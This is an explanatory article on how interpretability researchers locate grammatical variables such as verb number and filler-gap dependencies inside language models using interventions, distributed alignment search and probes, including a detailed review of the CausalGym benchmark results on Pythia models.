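# Subspaces for syntactic agreement and other grammatical phenomena in language models

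## Agreement, filler-gap dependencies and the parts of a language model

English speakers write *The author near the senators is* but *The authors near the senators are*. The verb must match its subject in number (singular or plural), regardless of the noun *senators* in between. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, computes a probability for every possible next word. Most models get this contrast right, giving *is* the higher probability after the first opening and *are* after the second. The openings differ only in the *s* on *authors*, so for the predictions to differ, something inside the model must also differ at the point where it predicts the verb. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses this pair as its running example of how to find that internal difference.

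The main tool is intervention, in which researchers run the model on both sentences and replace a small part of its internal activity in one run with the corresponding part from the other. Often that part is a single direction in a space of a thousand or more dimensions. If the model now gives *are* the higher probability after *The author near the senators*, the swapped part plausibly encodes number in a form that the model uses. Researchers have applied the same procedure to questions, to words such as *any* and *ever*, and to languages other than English. The method requires access to a model's internals, so researchers use open models, most of them small.

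### The grammatical phenomena

In subject-verb number agreement, the verb takes its number from the subject, even when other nouns are closer. Linguists call a noun between the subject and verb an attractor if its number differs from the subject's, like *senators* in *The author near the senators is*. Michaelov and Arnett (2025) note in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* that attractors can cause agreement errors in both people and language models. Statistics over adjacent words are misleading in these sentences. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) point out in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* that *cabinets are* is a much more likely sequence than *cabinet are*, yet the correct sentence is *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*.

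A filler-gap dependency links a displaced phrase, the filler, to the empty position where the reader interprets it, the gap. In *I know what the lion devoured yesterday*, the filler *what* stands for the thing eaten, and the gap follows *devoured*, a verb that otherwise requires an object. Replacing *what* with *that* makes the sentence ungrammatical, although the three words before the gap stay the same. The filler can also be much further from the gap, as in *I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour last night*.

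Some constructions, called islands, do not allow a gap inside them when the filler is outside. The linguist John Robert Ross described them in 1967. *I know what the librarian placed on the wrong shelf* is grammatical, but *I know what the patron got angry after the librarian placed on the wrong shelf* is not, because the gap is inside an *after* clause. The two sentences are identical from *the librarian* onward, so the words near the gap do not distinguish the grammatical sentence from the ungrammatical one.

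Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words such as *any* and *ever* that need a licensing context, typically negation. *No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown* can continue with *any*, but if the sentence starts with *The consultant*, it needs *some* instead. The choice depends on the first word, ten words earlier, which is the only difference between the two versions.

Wilcox and colleagues compared a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, with four neural networks, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a word, in four versions of each test sentence, with and without a filler and with and without a gap. If a model has learned the filler-gap dependency, an earlier *what* should lower the surprisal of *yesterday* right after *devoured*, and raise the surprisal of an object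 such as *the gazelle* in that position. All four neural networks showed this interaction, but the 5-gram model did not. The networks still showed it, though more weakly, with five layers of embedded clauses.

For these *after* clauses, the effect of the filler shrank sharply in all four networks. The same networks carried an expectation about gender into the same clauses without loss (*The actress got mad after they insulted her performance*), so it is unlikely that complicated clauses block all information.

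### What a transformer computes

Most of the experiments use the Pythia models, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released in *Pythia* (2023) in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained every size on the same public English text in the same order and saved 154 snapshots of each model during training. Researchers can therefore compare a large model with a small one, or a finished model with its earlier states, while the training data stay fixed.

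Pythia models are transformers, like nearly all current language models. Pythia-1B, for example, has about a billion parameters and 16 layers. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 2,048 numbers for each. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After any layer, the residual stream at a position is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. A last step turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

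Each layer contains two kinds of component. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, and Pythia-1B has eight of them per layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the output of a head at position i as

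W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The matrix W_V picks out what the head reads there. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much of it goes to position i, and the matrix W_O determines how the result enters the residual stream at i. Where a head reads from and what it copies are thus separate matters, which becomes important once researchers try to infer a head's function from its attention weights alone.

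Suppose that each word in the two sentences about authors and senators is one token. Before the first layer there are five vectors, and changing *author* to *authors* alters only the second. The model predicts the verb from the fifth position, *senators*, where the vector is so far identical in both sentences. Only attention heads can carry the difference from the subject to that position, because MLPs work within a single position. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a transformer that has no layers, which can at best reproduce the statistics of adjacent word pairs. Such a model would give the same probabilities after both sentences, because both end in *senators*.

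*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) divides agreement into three steps that any mechanism for it needs: recognise and store the subject's number, move that information to the position of the prediction, and favour the matching verb form there. The move can take more than one step. A head might first copy the information to *near*, and a head in a later layer might copy it from there. As Arora and colleagues argue, layers pass information on only through the residual stream, so whatever distinguishes the two sentences must be present at some position after every layer to affect the verb. Researchers can therefore look for it at each layer.

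There may be no good answer to which of a vector's 2,048 entries researchers should look at to find grammatical number. According to Elhage and colleagues, rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the individual entries have no special status. Grammatical number could just as well lie along a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many entries. A vector's position along that direction is a single value, which might be high for plural and low for singular. One or more such directions make up a subspace, and most studies of grammar work with a subspace.

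### Behaviour, decodability and causal use

The oldest evidence about grammar in language models comes from behaviour. In minimal-pair testing, researchers compare a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that differs in one respect, and check which gets the higher probability at the critical word. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, did this with sentences such as *The farmer near the clerks knows many people*. They counted a success only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject, so a model couldn't succeed by always preferring the same verb form. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia models do this early in training, giving the singular verb the higher probability whatever the subject. The models were therefore right in half of all single comparisons, but scored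 below 2% when they had to get both members of a pair right.

Pythia-1B passed 99% of the pairs by step 2,000 of about 143,000, but only 94.8% at the end of training. The remaining errors were all on sentences with attractors. Accuracy does not show how strong the preference is, since a model passes even if it gives the correct verb a probability of 0.5001 and the incorrect one 0.4999. Many researchers therefore also report the logarithm of the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities.

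Good scores on agreement tests can have more than one explanation. Michaelov and Arnett followed Pythia-type models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training and scored each type of sentence separately. At first the models favoured whichever form of the verb was more frequent, then they matched the verb to the noun directly before it. For *is* and *are*, accuracy rose sharply where a plural subject stood right before the verb or had another plural noun after it, and fell sharply where a plural noun followed a singular subject. Performance on all sentence types rose only after that. If the test set had contained few attractors (nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number), the models would have seemed to know the grammatical rule while they were still matching the verb to the nearest noun.

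Even consistently good behaviour does not reveal the mechanism behind it. Pythia-1B was about as accurate at step 2,000 as at the end of training, but Yao and colleagues found that two attention heads controlled its agreement early on and a different head controlled it later.

Decodability is a second kind of evidence. Researchers record activations (the vectors that part of the model produces at a word position) and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as the subject's number from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, describe this as necessary but not sufficient for use, since a model can use only the information it contains and may not use all of it.

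Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, show that probes can recover number from networks whose task did not require it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples with singular subjects, so that number could not help with the task. Probes recovered subject number from the resulting sentence vectors with 76 to 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. For networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data, accuracy was 77 to 82%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. These networks were older designs, but transformers can also retain a property simply because their input contained it.

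Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found something similar in BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. They erased properties from its last layer and checked whether it still predicted words correctly. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Erasing coarse parts of speech cut it to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only about four points, so the procedure can do damage when it removes information the model uses. Earlier layers may still use the information about phrases, and erasing it lowered accuracy by about a point when the words to be predicted were hidden. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasure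 hurt word prediction.

Attention weights call for the same caution. GPT-2 has heads that reliably attend from a verb to its subject, but the model may not depend on them to find the subject. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, forced four such heads in the smallest GPT-2 to attend to the wrong noun, and on average the model still favoured continuations that fitted the true subject. Other parts of the network may supply the same information.

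Evidence of causal use comes from changing the activation, for example by erasing information from it, and seeing whether the verb changes. Lasri and colleagues erased number from BERT's activations at the subject. Agreement got worse when they removed the directions along which BERT encodes number for nouns, but not when they removed the directions for verbs at the same position.

The other way is replacement, which needs a different kind of sentence pair. The minimal pairs used in behavioural tests include an ungrammatical sentence, such as *The author near the senators are*, which does little to show how a model arrives at the right verb. Arora and colleagues therefore keep only the grammatical sentences and cut them off before the verb. The result is a counterfactual pair, two grammatical inputs that differ in one property and call for different next words. The base is the input that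 the model processes, and the source supplies the replacement activity. With *The author near the senators* as base and *The authors near the senators* as source, a successful replacement raises the probability of *are* and lowers that of *is*.

However, replacing too much of the activation proves little. Swapping the entire vector at the subject before the first layer is equivalent to changing *author* to *authors* in the input, and the verb changes to agree as it always does. The result is informative when replacing a much smaller part of the activation has the same effect.

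## How a grammatical variable is located in a subspace

To test whether part of a network encodes grammatical number, researchers first write the hypothesis as a small causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for computing some of them from others. Agreement needs only three variables. The sentence determines the subject's number, which determines whether the verb is *is* or *are*. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) uses an equally small model for filler-gap dependencies. Its one intermediate variable, FILLER_PRESENT, is 1 if the sentence has a filler and 0 if not, and determines which word should come next.

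### What it means to play a variable's role

The middle variable of the agreement model is number. For *The author near the senators*, the number is singular and the verb is *is*. Overwriting that number with the one from *The authors near the senators* changes the verb to *are*, although the sentence is still about one author. A part of the network plays the role of number if overwriting that part changes the network's verb in the same way.

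Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that a complete causal account of any network already exists, since researchers can read off every weight and activation. It just doesn't help anyone understand the network. What they look for instead is a simpler model that is faithful to what happens inside. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define this as follows. Let L be the network, H the small model, and τ a translation from the network's states to the small model's values. Then H is an abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention i,

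τ( L[i](x) ) = H[τ(i)]( τ(x) )

On the left, researchers intervene in the network and translate the result. For agreement, the translation could be "*are*" whenever *are* gets a higher probability than *is*. On the right, they translate the input and the intervention, then run the small model. The two results must match. Large networks rarely meet this standard fully, so Geiger and colleagues also report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect.

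This test can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One small model of this task checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Another stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. Both give the right answer for every input. In the trained network, swaps matched the pair-checking model's predictions up to 100% of the time and the other model's at most 55% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

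### Swapping one coordinate

Earlier studies matched each variable to a group of individual entries in an activation. Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show how this can fail. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two internal values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, and this rule gives the correct answer for every input. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying h₁ from the source into the base raises it only from −0.34 to 0.60, so the sum reaches 1.54 and the answer stays "false". The answer would have changed to "true" if h₁ stood for the first input. If researchers instead rotate both internal vectors back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate from the source into the base, and rotate the result forward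 again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer changes to "true". This works because the network stores the first input along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂.

Most studies of grammar swap the coordinate along one such direction. If b is the base activation, s the source activation at the same place, and a the direction, written as a vector of length one, then

new b = b + (s·a − b·a)a

The dot product s·a multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the source's coordinate along a. The formula replaces the base's coordinate along a with the source's.

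Suppose activations had only two entries, with a = (0.8, 0.6), b = (3, 1) and s = (−3, 2):

- The base's coordinate is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.
- The source's coordinate is −3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = −1.2.
- The difference is −4.2, and −4.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−3.36, −2.52).
- The new activation is (3, 1) + (−3.36, −2.52) = (−0.36, −1.52).

The new activation has the source's value, −1.2, along a. It keeps the base's value, −1, along (−0.6, 0.8), the direction at right angles to a. The source's value in that direction, 3.4, is not used. So if a encodes only grammatical number, the swap changes only the number of *author*.

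Doubling the length of a would move b four times as far, but a and −a give the same result. Researchers therefore need not know which end of the direction stands for plural, or how large a plural value should be, because the source sentence supplies the value. Steering, a related technique that adds a fixed vector to the activation, lacks this safeguard, and Geiger and colleagues warn that it can produce activations that no input would. A swap at least uses a coordinate from a real sentence, although its combination with the rest of b may still be one that no input would produce.

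### Measuring the effect with ODDS

Interchange intervention accuracy only counts whether the answer changes. To measure by how much the preference moves, Arora and colleagues use a log odds-ratio, which later papers call ODDS:

ODDS = ln( p(base word) / p(source word) ) before the swap + ln( p(source word) / p(base word) ) after it

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to *is* and 0.1 to *are* after *The author near the senators*. With the swap, it assigns 0.1 to *is* and 0.5 to *are*. Before the swap, *is* was 6 times as likely as *are*, and now *are* is 5 times as likely as *is*. ODDS is ln 6 + ln 5 = ln 30, or about 3.4. A swap with no effect scores 0, and one that makes the originally likelier verb even more likely relative to the other scores below 0.

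ODDS can be positive even if the swap does not make the model prefer *are*. If the swap left both verbs with a probability of 0.3, ODDS would be ln 6, about 1.8. ODDS also leaves out the probabilities of all other words. If the swap had reduced *is* to 0.001 and *are* to 0.005, ODDS would again be ln 30, although neither verb would now be likely.

Scores also depend on how confident the model was before the swap. A complete swap makes the model respond exactly as it does to the source sentence. If the model prefers the correct verb by 9 to 1 in both sentences, a complete swap gives an ODDS score of ln 81, about 4.4. If it prefers the correct verb by 99 to 1, the score is about 9.2. A higher score in a larger model may therefore reflect more confident predictions rather than a cleaner encoding of number.

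### Learning the direction

Researchers usually don't know a in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues proposed, learns it from examples. For one layer and one word position, the one-dimensional version works like this:

1. Freeze all of the model's weights and start with a random direction a.
2. Run the model on the source sentence and record the activation s.
3. Run it on the base sentence, replace b using the formula above, and let the later layers compute a prediction.
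4. Calculate the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model now gives to the source's word. If *are* gets 0.1, the loss is 2.3. If it gets 0.5, the loss is 0.7.
5. Adjust a slightly so as to reduce the loss, and repeat with more pairs.

Training adjusts 2,048 numbers in Pythia-1B and leaves the model's own parameters, about a billion, fixed. Arora and colleagues sample 200 pairs from a template and use each pair in both directions, from singular to plural and from plural to singular. Training takes 100 steps, with four of these 400 examples per step. They then measure ODDS on 100 examples whose sentences did not occur in training. Memorised sentences therefore can't explain the result, but this is a weak test of generality because the new sentences come from the same template and reuse its vocabulary.

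Different random starts can lead to different directions, so some researchers repeat the training. Desai and Nair use at least six starts, and *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of islands, uses five.

The loss depends only on the source word's probability, so it does not require *a* to represent number. Most doubts about what DAS finds start from this fact.

### How many dimensions a variable needs

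For a subspace of d dimensions, researchers train d directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and swap the coordinates along each:

new b = b + Σₖ (s·aₖ − b·aₖ)aₖ

If d equals the number of entries in the activation, this replaces b with s entirely. This case is activation patching, which needs no training because there are no directions to choose.

Standard DAS cannot learn the subspace's size, d. Geiger and colleagues tried several sizes, and *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual routine of training separately for each size, keeping the best and testing it on swaps held out from training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns the size by training a mask of values between 0 and 1 that set how much of each rotated coordinate to take from the source.

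A larger subspace can encode more than the intended variable. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. They found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails the other, as *dog* entails *mammal*, and swapping its values between inputs had the predicted effect every time. But a second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network had stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation.

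Grammatical number in English has only two values, and Arora and colleagues expect one dimension to be enough for such variables. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces. In the simplest case, every plural activation would differ from its singular counterpart by the same vector v. If the direction a is parallel to v, the formula turns b into exactly s, so swapping one coordinate has the same effect as replacing the whole activation. If the difference varies from noun to noun, swapping along a single direction leaves part of it unchanged, but this affects the verb only if later layers respond to that part. A variable with three values, such as German gender, could need two dimensions, because three points need not lie on one line.

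Researchers still usually choose a one-dimensional subspace, as in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Using only one dimension does not make the result reliable, since the illusion described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) can affect single directions as well as larger subspaces.

### Searching layers and positions

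DAS finds a direction at a given layer and token position. Researchers have to try each combination, because the position that carries grammatical number can change from layer to layer. For *The author near the senators* in Pythia-1B, with 16 layers and five positions, this means training 80 directions. Arora and colleagues used about 400 GPU hours for the CausalGym comparison.

The intervention can skip positions before the first difference between the two sentences, because b and s are identical there and the formula changes nothing. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, therefore start at the filler. From that point on, each position in the base needs a counterpart in the source. Words may split into different numbers of tokens, so Arora and colleagues match the last token of each slot in the template.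 Across languages, a counterpart may not exist. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* leaves out the verb position for German and Dutch, where the verb of an embedded clause comes at the end.

Most studies intervene on the residual stream, which shows where the information is but not which component put it there. *Causal Drawbridges* also trains directions on the outputs of attention heads and on MLP activations, to see what each contributes.

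The search produces a grid of average ODDS values, with a row for each layer and a column for each position. There are two common ways of summarising it. Here is a grid with invented numbers for a model with three layers:

| | *author* | *near* | *senators* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

CausalGym's overall score averages the highest value across positions in each layer (6, 5 and 10), which gives 7. This score is high only if a method finds an effective direction in every layer. Boguraev and colleagues use MAX ODDS, which takes the highest value across layers at each position, giving 6 for *author*, 3 for *near* and 10 for *senators*. They use the maximum because they want to know where in the model a feature is most effective, so layers where it has little effect at a given position should not lower its score.

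MAX ODDS and CausalGym's overall score are not on the same scale. At the best position, MAX ODDS is the highest value in the grid, so it is never lower than CausalGym's score for that grid. Desai and Nair nevertheless interpret MAX ODDS using bands based on CausalGym's scores, with 3 to 6 as emerging to moderate structure and anything above 8 as a strong mechanism. A MAX ODDS of 8 is weaker evidence than an overall score of 8, because a single layer is enough to reach it. Their result of 10.6 for questions in a small model is therefore not directly comparable to CausalGym's 10.7 for Pythia-1B, which is an average over layers and 29 tasks.

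Boguraev and colleagues avoid part of this problem when they test a direction on a new construction. They divide the direction's MAX ODDS on the new construction by its MAX ODDS on the constructions it was trained on, so a ratio of 1 means it works equally well on both. This makes constructions easier to compare within a model, though the maximum can still come from a layer that scored well by chance.

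Training settings also affect the scores. In Arora and colleagues' tests on Pythia-70M, the overall score for DAS rose from 0.02 to 7.21 in the first 25 training steps and ended at 7.55. When they cut the learning rate to a fifth, it ended at 5.57. The model and tasks were the same in both runs, so a two-point gap between studies does not necessarily mean that their models encode grammar differently.

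### Other ways to obtain a direction

The formula works with any direction, whatever its origin. Arora and colleagues compare DAS with five other methods and with random directions:

| Method | How it obtains the direction | Uses labels (e.g. singular or plural)? | Uses the model's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trains it so that the swap makes the source's word more probable | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier to separate the two classes and takes its weights | Yes | No |
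| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other | Yes | No |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Takes the difference in means and adjusts it for the variation within each class | Yes | No |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Takes the direction along which activations vary most | No | No |
| 2-means | Sorts activations into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other | No | No |

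If μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages, difference in means uses the direction μ₁ − μ₂, and LDA uses Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where Σ is a matrix that describes how activations vary within a class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which, for example, singular nouns differ a lot from one another.

PCA and 2-means find grammatical number only if it is one of the biggest differences between the activations. Suppose the first entry of each activation vector is 1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, while the second ranges from −5 to 5 depending on the noun's topic. The difference in means points along the first entry because topics average out. The top PCA component points along the second, and swapping that coordinate would change the topic but not the number.

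A probe is trained on the labels but can still pick a direction that the model doesn't use. For example, two entries might both encode number, while later layers use only the first. If the second is less noisy, the probe relies mostly on it because it separates the classes better. Swapping along the probe's direction then hardly affects the verb. DAS would move towards the first entry, since only changes there make the source's verb more likely.

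How researchers train a probe also affects its score. In Pythia-70M, Arora and colleagues got an overall score of 1.72 from ordinary probes and 2.70 from probes trained with a strong penalty on large weights. They leave open why the penalty helps.

Only DAS uses the model's predictions during training, and it is then scored on changing those predictions. It has the largest average effect in CausalGym, but Arora and colleagues attribute much of its lead to training on the predictions.

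## CausalGym: 29 grammatical tasks across model sizes

Arora and colleagues built CausalGym to compare these methods on many grammatical phenomena under the same conditions. They started from SyntaxGym, the collection of English test suites that Hu, Gauthier and colleagues had used to test language models' behaviour.

### From test suites to templates

Each SyntaxGym suite covers one phenomenon and has fewer than 50 items. For agreement across a prepositional phrase, an item has four sentences, which pair a singular and a plural subject with both the right and the wrong verb form. Arora and colleagues keep only the two grammatical sentences. A grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence with the same subject are identical up to the verb, so the model's activations before the verb are identical too, and swapping them would change nothing.

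CausalGym also had to use the same attractor in both sentences of a pair. SyntaxGym always gives the attractor the opposite number to the subject, so its grammatical sentences begin *The author near the senators* and *The authors near the senator*. Both nouns differ between these sentences, so a swap could affect the verb through either one.

Training a direction requires far more than 50 examples, so Arora and colleagues turned each suite into a template whose slots can take words from any item. To make a pair, a program picks singular for one sentence and plural for the other, draws a subject and a verb of each kind, and fills the remaining slots with the same words in both. The researchers manually removed any options that would have produced doubtful sentences. Because the program draws the two subjects separately, the nouns can differ in more than number. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel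 and Ayvaz (2026) re-examine CausalGym's results and build versions of its six number tasks in which only the subject's number changes.

SyntaxGym originally had 33 suites. Arora and colleagues dropped two on centre-embedded clauses, which gave no grammatical pairs, merged six on reflexive pronouns into three, and added a new task on pronoun gender. That makes 29 tasks in five groups:

| Group | Tasks | Example of the two inputs | Expected next word |
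|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The *guard / guards* behind the managers | is / are |
| Licensing | 7 | The *farmer / farmers* behind the actors embarrassed | himself / themselves |
| Garden paths | 6 | As the criminal *slept / shot* the woman | was / for |
| Gross syntactic state | 4 | *While the / The* lawyers lost the plans | they / full stop |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know *that / what* the uncle grabbed | him / full stop |

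The agreement group has three tasks on subject-verb agreement and one on gender (*John walked because he*). The licensing group has three tasks on reflexives and four on the NPIs *any* and *ever*. Readers are likely to misread garden-path sentences at first. After *As the criminal slept*, *the woman* must begin the main clause, so a verb can follow. After *As the criminal shot*, *the woman* is more likely to be the object. "Gross syntactic state" means whether a main clause is still to come, as it is after *While the lawyers lost the plans*. Six of the long-distance tasks cover filler-gap dependencies, and the other two cover clefts. One cleft begins *What the young man did was*, which should be followed by a verb like *make*.

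The word a task counts as correct is not always the only grammatical one. *I know what the uncle grabbed him* looks wrong, but it is fine if *with* comes next. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to some of SyntaxGym's filler-gap suites, in which no version is ungrammatical up to the measured word. These tasks therefore measure which word a model predicts, and a grammatical prediction can be marked wrong. Accuracy on the simplest filler-gap task, which the example above comes from, was 80% in the smallest model and 77% in the largest.

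### Results by model size

Arora and colleagues ran DAS and the other methods on nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with 400 training and 100 test examples per task. The table gives the average overall score across the 29 tasks. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model gave the expected word a higher probability than the alternative, so guessing would score 0.50. The last column is for activation patching.

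| Parameters | Accuracy | DAS | Probe | Difference in means | Random | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.62 | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.03 | 1.40 |
| 31M | 0.74 | 5.82 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 0.02 | 2.44 |
| 70M | 0.77 | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 0.03 | 2.81 |
| 160M | 0.82 | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 0.02 | 3.17 |
| 410M | 0.86 | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 0.05 | 4.16 |
| 1B | 0.86 | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 0.03 | 4.23 |
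| 1.4B | 0.88 | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 0.02 | 4.11 |
| 2.8B | 0.88 | 8.88 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.01 | 4.38 |
| 6.9B | 0.89 | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 0.01 | 4.20 |

DAS has the largest effect at every size. Random directions have almost no effect, so changing the model's preference requires a specific direction. In the 6.9B model, PCA scores 1.81, 2-means 1.87, and LDA only 0.27.

The effect of DAS peaks at 1B parameters and the probe's levels off by 410M, while accuracy continues to rise slightly with model size. Small differences between the larger models probably mean little, because Arora and colleagues tuned the learning rate for DAS on only the three smallest models and ran models from 1B upwards at lower numerical precision.

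Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in the released code that makes the scores for the probe and the difference in means too low. The code mixes up the token positions of the base and source sentences. This has no effect when both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the relevant slot, as in all the NPI and filler-gap tasks. On the other 19 tasks, the code reads the wrong token for 12% to 100% of training pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the error and re-ran those tasks in the five models up to 410M. The difference in means rose from 58–78% of the whole-activation score to 96–98%, and the probes did about as well. DAS still scored highest on all 19 tasks in all five models.

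### The control task

DAS trains on the model's output, so it might force a change that has nothing to do with grammar. To measure this, Arora and colleagues created a control task by replacing each task's expected words with *dog* and *give*. In the gender task, for example, *dog* replaces *he* and *give* replaces *she*. A model would not normally continue *John walked because* with *dog*, so a method that succeeds on the control task has itself created the link between *John* and *dog*. Selectivity is the ODDS on the real task minus the ODDS on the control task, averaged in the same way as the overall score.

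| Parameters | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Whole-activation selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 70M | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| 410M | 3.96 | 4.20 | 4.45 |
| 1B | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 |
| 6.9B | 2.48 | 3.79 | 4.36 |

DAS no longer leads at 70M, and probes are more selective from 160M upwards. In the 6.9B model, DAS scores 9.95 on the real tasks but has a selectivity of only 2.48, so it must have averaged at least 7.5 on the control tasks at the positions where it did best on the real ones. DAS was better at making the model output control-task words such as *dog* or *give* than the probe was at changing the model's output on the real tasks.

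A method scores well on ODDS if it shifts the model's preference a lot, by whatever means, but it scores well on selectivity only if it shifts the preference between the real words more than between the arbitrary ones. This is easy for a probe because it isn't trained on the output words. Replacing them with arbitrary words like *dog* and *give* doesn't change the probe's direction, which is unlikely to affect those words. High selectivity therefore shows that little of the effect comes from fitting the output, but it doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction.

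The control words are not quite neutral either. In the 6.9B model, the probe's selectivity on the simpler cleft task (10.39) exceeds its ODDS (4.53), so its control score must be negative. This is probably because *give* is a verb and fits much better after *What the young man did was* than after *What the young man ate was*. *Give* also agrees with plural subjects, which could affect the number tasks. Selectivity is therefore best read as a rough correction, especially for single tasks.

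### Strong and weak effects

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are some of the published scores for the 6.9B model:

| Task | Accuracy | DAS | Probe | Whole activation | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number across a prepositional phrase | 0.99 | 4.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 | 3.58 | 5.83 |
| *Ever* after *no*, across an object relative clause | 0.99 | 15.05 | 6.75 | 6.91 | 1.04 | 7.31 |
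| *While the lawyers* / *The lawyers* | 0.87 | 18.25 | 2.52 | 5.42 | 5.45 | 1.47 |
| Garden path with transitive or intransitive verb, longer version | 0.71 | 2.58 | 0.98 | 1.86 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Gap after a preposition, *who* as filler | 0.95 | 12.97 | 6.57 | 6.69 | 2.82 | 6.18 |
| Gap under four embedded clauses | 0.52 | 4.44 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

Verb number is the most convincing case, because intervening on a single direction has about the same effect as replacing the whole activation, whether or not the method for finding that direction trains on the output. On the NPI task, DAS has more than twice the effect of replacing the whole activation, but its effect on the control task is nearly as large.

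DAS is more selective than the probe on ten of the 29 tasks. Nine of those ten involve garden paths or gross syntactic state, where the coding error lowered the probe's scores, so the error may explain at least part of DAS's advantage. The probe is more selective on all 11 agreement and licensing tasks.

DAS can have a large effect even when the model is bad at the task. With a gap under four embedded clauses, Pythia-160M is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that even replacing the entire sentence changes its preference by only −0.10, slightly in the wrong direction. The published DAS score for this task and model is 4.33. A method that only transferred what the model computes could not score nearly that high, because the model's behaviour hardly changes. Arora and colleagues even found DAS effects in a newly initialised model.

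Swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a two-entry activation where the source differs from the base by (1, 0) and the model's preference shifts by the sum of the changes in both entries. Replacing the whole activation shifts the preference by 1. Swapping along the direction (0.92, 0.38) adds (0.85, 0.35) to the base, which shifts the preference by about 1.21. The extra effect comes from the second entry, which the swap changes even though it is the same in both inputs.

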